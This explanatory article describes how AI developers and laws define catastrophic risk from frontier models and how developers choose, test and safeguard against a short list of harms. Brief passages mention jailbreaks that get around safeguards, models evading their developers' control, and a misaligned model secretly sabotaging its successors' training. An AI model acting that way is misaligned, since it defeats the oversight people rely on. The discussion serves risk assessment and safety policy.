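# How "catastrophic risk" from large language models is defined, and how developers choose which harms to test for

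## What a developer has to decide before releasing a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the best-known ones. Most of these companies have published a policy on how they test a new model for the most serious harms it might cause, and what they will do if the tests turn out badly. People in the field call these policies frontier safety frameworks and call the risk of such harms catastrophic risk, although each company and each law defines "catastrophic" differently.

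Just before a launch, a developer has a finished model, limited time for testing, and a list of harms that somebody might do with the model or that the model might do by itself. The list is usually short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three entries. The developer can release the model to everyone, restrict it (for instance by blocking some kinds of request or by admitting only customers it has checked), or withhold it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. The choice begins before launch. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from sealed-off research to use by its own employees, and another before outside customers get it.

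### From a threat model to residual risk

For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree and no experience of weapons work might want to use a chatbot to produce and release a known, deadly biological agent.

The developer starts with a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what could cause a harm with a model, and by which steps. In the case of the lone graduate, the steps run from getting materials, through laboratory work, to release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, analysts can begin with a catastrophe and ask how a model might help cause it, or begin with something the model does well and ask how people might misuse it. They consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study the history of comparable technologies. The term comes from computer security, where, as *Open Problems in Frontier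 AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, it means looking for threats to a system, but in AI the system is often the source of the threat.

Once the developer has a list of steps, it can test the model on them. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what harm will follow. For the graduate's case, the developer might check whether the model answers questions about laboratory practice as well as specialists do, or run an uplift study, which tests whether novices get further with the model than without it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that Anthropic used both a public biology benchmark and trials with novices to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

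A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do during testing. A finished chatbot usually refuses questions about weapons, so testing it partly measures its refusals. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) therefore planned to test versions trained for the particular misuse and without any protections, which it called the "worst known case". It planned to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve policies it compared, though the other five developers may test just as hard without committing to it.

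The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it says a model needs stronger protections. In the example, the threshold would be the ability to give someone with basic scientific training significant help in making and using such a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold at roughly this level. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds from threat models. It traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities a model needs to follow them. OpenAI has two levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, because of the model's hacking ability.

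It is often hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and has applied the stricter protections anyway. OpenAI was similarly unsure about Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level, which it settled on more than three weeks later.

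Safeguards are measures that stop a capability from causing harm. To keep the graduate from getting help with a weapon, a developer can run a classifier, a second program that screens questions and answers for weapons content, and exempt vetted researchers. It can also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around the protections. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the classifier.

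Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A user might find a jailbreak, or split a harmful project into questions that seem too innocent for a classifier to block. The Frontier Model Forum describes a second kind of threshold for this stage, used to decide whether the model with its safeguards is acceptable to deploy. OpenAI's 2023 framework applied a fixed rule. The company would grade each risk from "low" to "critical" before and after its protections, and it could deploy a model only if the grade after them was "medium" or below.

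Anthropic now leaves more to judgment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report every three to six months that assesses the "leftover risk" for each threat model and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Outsiders have trouble predicting these judgments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' policies, attributes this to vague commitments. On its scale, a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the current median.

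### Capability and risk

The thresholds in this chain describe what a model can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that capabilities are "only the source of risk", so measuring them is not enough to measure the risk. A model might explain laboratory work perfectly and still add little danger if nobody with a motive uses it, or if those who do can't get the materials. Testing abilities separately can also understate the risk, because two that each look tolerable alone may be dangerous in combination.

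The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a model's capability does not guarantee harm, but treats it as a sign that the developer should investigate further. Developers also have a practical reason to concentrate on capability, because they can measure it before release, whereas they cannot use a laboratory test to predict how many people will attempt an attack.

### Expected harm

Risk analysts connect the two with a short formula. In the version that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply to each route to harm, it reads:

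**expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt the graduate's kind of attack 10 times a year, that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and that a success kills 10,000 people. Then the expected deaths are 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 a year. If a new model doubles the chance of success to 0.2%, it adds another 100 expected deaths a year. A model could also change the number of attempts or the number of deaths per success.

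| Invented scenario | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Model doubles the chance of success | 10 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 200 |
| Model doubles the number of attempts | 20 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 200 |
| Model makes each success half as deadly again | 10 | 0.1% | 15,000 | 150 |
| All three together | 20 | 0.2% | 15,000 | 600 |

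An expected value of 100 deaths a year here means about a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000, and otherwise no deaths. If the model doubles an attacker's chance of success, the yearly chance of disaster rises to about 2%. The probability of a decade without such a disaster is then roughly 90% without the model and 82% with it, so a developer would learn very little from ten years without an attack about whether its model had doubled the danger.

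The number of attempts depends on how many people try and how often each of them tries. Murray and colleagues estimate the two separately, as does the companion study of hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which expresses its result as economic damage per year. A model could lead more people to try by making the project look feasible to those who would otherwise have dropped the idea, and it could let each person try more often by making each attempt quicker.

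An attacker has to get through every step, so the chance of success is usually the product of the chances at each step. If the graduate faces three steps and has a 10% chance at each, given success at the ones before, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A model that raises the chance at one step to 20% doubles the overall chance, while one that raises all three to 20% multiplies it by eight and increases expected deaths from 100 to 800. But if one step stays close to impossible, help with the others hardly changes the overall chance. A developer therefore wants to know which step holds attackers back, and a test of a single step can't establish the overall chance.

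Most calculations vary only some of the factors. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument that a protected chatbot is safe enough to offer, fixes the number of attempts per year and lets the chatbot affect risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attempts and, on some routes, the chance of success, but hold the harm per success constant. These simplifications are reasonable, but they can bias the result. If a model draws in new attackers, a calculation with a fixed number of attempts will underestimate the risk.

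The same model, with the same test scores, can carry quite different risks depending on how the developer releases it. The risk estimate is therefore multiplied by a factor called exposure. Anterola and colleagues set exposure at 1 for a model that the public can use over the internet on the developer's own servers. It is below 1 if only vetted users have access. It can be above 1 if the weights are open for anybody to download, since users can then copy the model, retrain it and strip out its protections. If vetted access had an exposure of 0.2 (again an invented figure), the 100 added deaths in the example would fall to 20.

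Nobody has good values for most of these quantities. Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges, then simulate many combinations to get a spread of possible outcomes. Anterola and colleagues describe their own hacking figures as illustrative and conclude that there is too little evidence in biology to support a numerical threshold. For now, the formula seems most useful for seeing which factor a piece of evidence bears on. A trial with novices, for example, provides evidence about the chance of success but not about the number of attempts.

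Anterola and colleagues say that their calculation does not determine release decisions. Even with exact values, someone would still have to decide how much expected harm is too much and what benefits could outweigh it. Aviation has an official limit on acceptable risk. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI developers have not agreed on a comparable limit.

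### How the frameworks came about

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the framework as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, while METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published none, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. New York has passed its RAISE Act, and the code of practice for the EU's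 AI Act sets similar expectations. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices correspond to the Californian and European rules. Companies keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its own. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds in November 2026, under which developers would show adequate safeguards before building systems beyond each threshold.

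People disagree about what counts as catastrophic, which determines whether a harm gets a threat model and a test. They also disagree about what a limited test can prove. Such a test covers one version of a model, a particular group of people and only part of a dangerous task, but the developer has to account for everyone who will use the model when deciding whether to release it.

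## How companies and laws define a catastrophe

There are two main ways to define how bad a harm must be to count as catastrophic. One is to set a number of deaths or dollars of damage, as OpenAI and California do. The other is to use "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, as Anthropic does in its current policy, though it started with numbers in 2023. The choice affects which harms a developer has to plan for and whether outsiders can check that it did.

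### Company definitions with a number

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" and gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples. The definition covered only devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model" and would not have happened without the model. Anthropic must have meant to include deaths caused by a terrorist who follows a chatbot's advice, even though a strict reading of "directly" would exclude them, because the same policy lists help with chemical and biological threats among its sources of catastrophic risk. In a footnote, the company explained that it wanted to leave out "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which it considered important but outside the policy's scope.

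OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. It used the same threshold for economic damage but was vaguer about how many people would have to be harmed. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". The definition explicitly included existential risk (roughly, threats to humanity's survival) and did not require the model to be the direct cause.

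In the 2025 version, OpenAI instead defined "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Replacing "many" with "thousands" made the definition clearer and probably raised the threshold, since 300 deaths would count as "many" but not "thousands". OpenAI wrote that it set the threshold high deliberately, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The company has since begun to rewrite the framework, so this wording may change.

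The main argument for a numerical threshold is that people outside the company can apply it. If a developer leaves a type of attack off its list, a critic can estimate how many people the attack might plausibly kill and, if the answer is in the thousands, point out that it meets the developer's own definition. The developer also can't quietly raise the threshold when a new model comes close to it. A threshold matters even more in a law, because companies have to know which incidents they must report and courts have to be able to decide whether a company failed to report one.

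But the company figures are imprecise, since "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000. The thresholds for deaths and economic damage in OpenAI's 2025 definition also don't match well. The lowest reading equates 2,000 deaths with $200 billion, or $100 million per death, so a purely economic harm has to be very large to qualify. The same calculation for California's current law gives about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured.

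None of these definitions specifies how likely the harm has to be. They set a minimum for one factor in the expected-harm formula, the harm per success, and leave the number of attempts and the chance of success to the developer's risk assessment.

### California's two attempts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill had four categories of critical harm, all of which the model had to have "caused or materially enabled":

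- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave "precise instructions" for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
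- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill set an exact monetary threshold, to be adjusted each year for inflation, but did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". Its last category was open-ended, which is a reasonable way to cover unforeseen harms. But because the bill also allowed the state's Attorney General to sue, a developer might have had to defend a release in court over a kind of harm that nobody had defined in advance.

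The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which became law in September 2025, has a closed list and a number for people. It requires disclosure and does not prohibit releases. For a risk to be a "catastrophic risk" under this law, all of the following have to hold:

- There is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing or deploying it, will "materially contribute" to the harm.
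- The harm is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

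Under SB 53, a model that gives expert help with a weapon creates a catastrophic risk only if the casualties or damage could also be large enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* incorrectly lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, any one of which would be enough.

The threshold of more than 50 people appears to combine deaths and serious injuries, so an incident that killed 40 people and seriously injured 11 would meet it. The statute does not define "serious injury", but it defines property as "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data probably counts. It is less clear whether a factory's lost sales count. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people and referred to "damage to rights in money or property".

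The words "single incident" mean that two attacks that each killed 30 people would not together count as a catastrophe, even if the same model contributed to both. Harm that builds up gradually doesn't count either. SB 1047 was broader on this point because it expressly included a "series of cyberattacks".

"Materially contribute" is also undefined, but it seems much easier to meet than Anthropic's 2023 wording. For example, a group with its own chemists might use a model to solve a production problem that it would otherwise have solved a month later. The model may well have contributed materially to the resulting attack, but the harm would fall outside Anthropic's old definition because the attack would have happened without the model.

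The law has three exclusions. The first covers information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Applying it requires comparing what a model provides with what people could get without such models. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. The definition also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the same harm from a model trained with fewer would not count.

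Perhaps most surprisingly, the definition seems to leave out some serious hacking, although the legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among its reasons for the law. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in software and write an attack program, makes the decisions itself at each stage, and does $5 billion of damage. The gang has not made a weapon of the listed kinds, the model has not escaped anyone's control, and humans oversaw its work throughout. SB 1047 would have covered this attack if the model had given precise instructions and the targets were critical infrastructure. A court could narrow the gap by deciding that a gang that sets a goal and leaves the model to pursue it has not provided "meaningful" oversight.

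Several legal duties depend on the definition. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework. A frontier developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties burden developers much less than having to withhold a model over every moderately large harm would, which may help explain why the legislature could accept a threshold of about 50 people when the companies had chosen thousands.

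### New York

New York adopted the same definition by amending its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version that the Future of Privacy Forum compared with California's law required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is a narrower test than a material contribution. In March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replace the definition from 1 January 2027.

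The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York's codified definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, opens with the same words as California's, including "materially contribute" and "serious injury". A developer can therefore largely do one analysis for both states. But New York has given its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules and enforce the law, so the two states could still interpret the undefined terms differently.

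### The plain-meaning approach

In a footnote to version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" broadly as the risk of the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition includes no number of deaths or dollars. Anthropic uses the term "in its plain meaning" and deals with statutory thresholds, such as California's, in separate documents.

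Other developers have also defined these harms without a figure. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers "severe harm" but gives no death toll for it. Meta's February 2025 framework described catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible.

There is a good case for not defining catastrophe only by deaths and dollars, because some of the outcomes that worry Anthropic most have no natural death toll. One threshold in its policy concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". An example would be a model that secretly interferes with the training of its successors. The interference itself would kill nobody and might not damage any property, so by the time it met a definition based on deaths and dollars, it would be too late to do anything. Another threshold concerns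 AI that speeds up research so much that it upsets the global balance of power, which would also be dangerous before it caused any deaths.

A numerical threshold can also distort a company's priorities. Staff might argue about whether an attack would kill 900 people or 1,100 when it would be more useful to study how to prevent it. The 2023 definition also excluded indirect social processes, while "fundamental destabilization" could include some of them.

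The drawback of the 2026 wording is that outsiders have little to hold the company to. An attack that killed 5,000 people was clearly a catastrophe under the 2023 policy, but it is hard to tell whether it would be one now. It would not threaten humanity's survival and might not destabilise any global system, but most people would call it catastrophic in the plain meaning of the word. Careful readers could disagree, and the company would act on its own reading. Readers could easily take the two examples in the footnote to imply a higher threshold than before, although Anthropic does not describe the change that way.

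The more specific parts of the policy partly make up for the loss of the number. The threshold for help to people with basic technical training, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". For novel weapons, the policy's yardstick is consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". An outsider can argue about whether a model crosses those thresholds without first settling what "catastrophic" means. But for a harm that has no threshold, a critic can argue only from the general definition, and Anthropic's is now very hard to use in that way.

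### Systemic risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act also sets no numerical threshold, but its definition is much broader than Anthropic's. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", through the many businesses and products that build on a model.

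This definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident or to cause any deaths. Widespread violations of people's rights could qualify, although they would not meet California's definition or OpenAI's. A risk is systemic mostly because it comes from the most capable models and can spread through their many users. A serious harm that a weaker model could cause just as well would probably not count, because it would not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

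OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with these laws, lists "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. California's definition has no such category. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. A broader definition can thus lead a company to list a harm before the company has a good way to test for it.

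### One document for the law, another for the company

OpenAI keeps this legal document separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic keeps its compliance documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and reflect changing practices, so it may define catastrophic risk differently from the legal document. It also does not depend on how much computing power went into a model. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the risks it considers most important and not "expand it to address every obligation we face".

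These reasons are sensible, because a company that operates in California, New York and Europe would otherwise have to write several incompatible definitions into one policy and revise it whenever a legislature changed one. But companies also have a legal incentive to keep a separate voluntary policy, which neither of them mentions. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could be penalised for breaking ambitious or experimental promises in that framework. A voluntary policy is easier to change, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

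The same company can have two definitions of the catastrophe it is trying to prevent. An attack that killed 200 people would fall within the scope of OpenAI's legal document but far below the threshold for "severe harm" in its *Preparedness Framework*. Readers who want to know why OpenAI released a model have to find out which definition it was applying.

The difference in death thresholds may matter less for testing than it seems to. For chemical and biological weapons, the middle tier in OpenAI's legal document has practically the same wording as the "High" threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI therefore looks for the same ability in a model, even though the legal threshold for deaths is perhaps 40 times lower (50 against at least 2,000).

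OpenAI's legal document also counts casualties differently from SB 53, the law it is meant to satisfy. OpenAI's figures are "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from one incident to which a model materially contributes. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet the statutory count but not OpenAI's. The difference probably doesn't narrow OpenAI's obligations, because OpenAI introduces its figures with "including", which makes them examples, and says elsewhere in the document that "systemic risks" covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. Still, an employee who used the figures as a quick test would wrongly exclude some attacks that injure many more people than they kill.

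| Definition | People | Money | What the model must do | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Directly cause harm that would not otherwise occur | Not required |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Severe harm to, or death of, "many" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Not required |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Not required |
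| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million for cyberattacks and for crimes by a model | Cause or materially enable one of three listed harms or a comparable one | Not required |
| California SB 53; New York's amended RAISE Act | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Materially contribute, through one of three kinds of conduct | Required |
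| OpenAI's legal document | More than 50 deaths, as an example | $1 billion in property, as an example | Materially contribute | Required in the example |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | Not specified | Not required |
| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | Pose a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale | Not required |

### Three past disasters

Applying these definitions to real events makes it easier to see how much the definitions differ. No AI model had any part in the three events below, but suppose a frontier model had materially contributed to each, with help that was not available from public sources.

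In March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on trains in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died, or fourteen counting a victim who died in 2020. Hospitals saw about 5,500 patients and classed 17 as critical and 37 as severe. Most of the others had milder symptoms or none.

If "serious injury" means a critical or severe case, the attack had at least 54 victims of the kind that SB 53 counts, just above the threshold of 50. It would have fallen short of the earlier draft's threshold of 100 unless some of the roughly 1,000 moderate cases also counted as serious. Expert-level help with a chemical weapon is one of the three listed kinds of conduct, so the attack meets the rest of the California definition, and therefore New York's. It would probably have met SB 1047's, since few people would deny that an attack that sends thousands to hospital causes mass casualties.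 It would not qualify under OpenAI's legal document if the "50 fatalities" were the only criterion applied.

The companies' own definitions mostly exclude the attack. It killed 13 people, while Anthropic's 2023 definition referred to thousands of deaths. OpenAI's 2025 definition also counts grave injuries, but the critical, severe and moderate cases together come to only about 1,050. Reaching even 2,000 would mean counting hundreds of patients with mild or no symptoms as gravely injured. The attack arguably fits OpenAI's 2023 definition, since 13 dead and dozens badly hurt could be "many individuals". It does not resemble Anthropic's current examples, because it did not threaten humanity or destabilise any global system. Under the EU definition, the answer depends less on the attack itself than on whether the model could give many other users the same help.

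The NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017 is not known to have killed anyone directly. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers spread destructive software through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software disabled computers at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

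That is ten times SB 53's threshold, although some of it was lost business and might not count as damage to property. The larger obstacle to counting the attack as a catastrophe is that people planned and launched it. If the model had only helped them write the software, the attack would fall outside the California and New York definitions however much damage it did. If they had given the model a goal and let it run the operation alone, the attack could qualify. SB 1047 would probably have covered both cases if the attack did enough damage to infrastructure important to California, though in the first case the model would also have had to give precise instructions.

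NotPetya's $10 billion in damage is also only a twentieth of $200 billion, the lowest reading of "hundreds of billions", so it would not have met Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe or OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. It is hard to call the attack a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, since most of the affected companies recovered within weeks or months. The EU definition fits better, because NotPetya disrupted large European businesses and spread from company to company, which is a fairly literal case of harm at scale. To meet that definition, though, the risk would still have to be specific to the most capable models.

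COVID-19 exceeds every figure in the table by a wide margin. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the International Monetary Fund projected in January 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. The pandemic meets OpenAI's definitions from both years, and Anthropic now uses it as a point of comparison. It would also meet Anthropic's 2023 definition if it could not have happened without a model's help. A model that made such a pandemic possible would very likely pose a systemic risk under the EU's definition.

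Whether the COVID-19 pandemic would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 depends on how it began. Its origin is still disputed, so the two cases here are hypothetical. If someone had used a model's expert help to create the virus as a weapon and had released it on purpose, the pandemic would meet the definition, assuming that a court treats the release and the years of infection that follow as a single incident. If scientists had used the same help in ordinary research and the virus had escaped by accident, the fifteen million deaths would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 or New York's law, because there would have been no weapon, no crime by the model and no loss of control over it.

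## The case for testing a short list of harms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each concentrate their most demanding tests on three or four kinds of harm, though all three accept that their models can do damage in other ways. They argue that thorough testing takes scarce time and expertise, so developers should focus it on the kinds of extreme harm that a model could cause and that people could not easily have caused before.

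### What thorough testing costs

OpenAI uses two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" run automatically on every model its framework covers, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. "Deep dives" take more resources and can include experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, assessments by outside organisations, and wet-lab studies, where people handle real biological materials. Because OpenAI now releases models more often, it relies on the automated tests and uses deep dives to check that they can still be trusted.

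Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes one of the expensive tests. Participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic ran this trial on Claude Opus 4 but did not repeat it for Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It applies the stricter protections to its strongest models anyway, and saves the expensive trials for weaker models that might be safe with lighter protections.

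Specialists are also in short supply. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 for help with chemical and biological weapons, urges the company to enlist more experts. It also warns that tests which depend on expert judgment may become impractical as models improve faster. If Anthropic already needs more experts to test for one kind of harm, it would need far more to test for twenty.

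Adding a harm to the list creates further burdens after testing. When a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level, the company has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, because knowledge that could help an attacker is often knowledge that a biologist needs. Anthropic describes the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 as narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks. A list with dozens of entries would cause more false alarms and block more ordinary work, and staff might start to treat a crossed threshold as routine.

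Anthropic also expects better results from concentrating on a few risks than from "spreading ourselves thin", partly because safeguards developed for one harm often carry over to others. For instance, a company that has built a classifier for questions about weapons can use similar methods to build one for questions about hacking.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", which it tests for at every major release, if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

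- Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the threat model ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome "as described" without frontier AI, using the tools of about 2021. The description can include the scale, the cost and the type of attacker.
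- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Biological weapons meet these criteria fairly easily. The risk is plausible because a model could coach a novice through the work that leads up to a release. OpenAI can measure much of the relevant ability with specialist-written questions on five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release. An outbreak could kill thousands of people, or millions if the pathogen spreads easily. The outcome is net new if it is described as an attack by a novice, because some experts could presumably have made such a weapon in 2021 but very few novices could have. And nobody can take back a pathogen after its release. Measurement is probably the weakest point, since a model can give a good answer about a laboratory procedure that a novice would still fail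 to carry out.

Online fraud is far more common than biological attacks, and it meets the first two criteria fairly easily. Criminals can use a chatbot to write convincing messages in languages they don't speak, and researchers could measure how often volunteers fall for them. Whether fraud is severe enough is a close call. A single scam falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but OpenAI's definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped criminals take an extra $1,000 from each of 200 million people, the losses would total $200 billion, which meets the lowest reading of "hundreds of billions".

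Fraud is harder to classify as "net new", because criminals were already using false messages to steal people's savings online in 2021. But it might qualify if the outcome is described more specifically, such as one person holding a million individual conversations with victims in a week for a few hundred dollars.

The last criterion excludes fraud most clearly. Each victim feels the loss immediately, but the total reaches hundreds of billions of dollars only after an enormous number of thefts. In the meantime, banks can block payments and refund customers, the police can investigate, and AI companies can close accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the company disrupted malicious operations in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026. These included both fraud and biological misuse, so Anthropic doesn't use this method only for lesser harms. But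 a company can use what it learns from early frauds to prevent later ones, while a single pandemic would do too much harm for the company to rely on learning that way.

OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The third fits the criteria less neatly because any severe harm would come indirectly, from what faster AI research produces. OpenAI worries that a rapid acceleration of that research would be hard to track and could have very harmful consequences that are difficult to predict and perhaps impossible to undo. Many other capabilities could also lead to severe harm indirectly, so OpenAI has to use judgment in choosing to track this one.

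### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose

Anthropic seems to weigh several considerations together rather than require a risk to meet each one. In the February report, Anthropic gives priority to threats that are highly likely and could do great damage, and in which AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and existing conditions. It compares each scenario with history and gives lower priority to types of attack that have been rare or not very damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others and whether there would be early warning signs. It sometimes roughly estimates the expected damage and sometimes reasons informally.

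Anthropic includes biological weapons on its list even though terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and those attacks caused limited casualties. It thinks that attackers have lacked knowledge and skill, which a model could supply. Anthropic also prioritizes sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, partly because it expects to gain early experience with problems that more capable systems will raise later.

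Anthropic kept the same four threat models in its August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. The four are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, the production of known chemical and biological weapons, and the production of novel ones.

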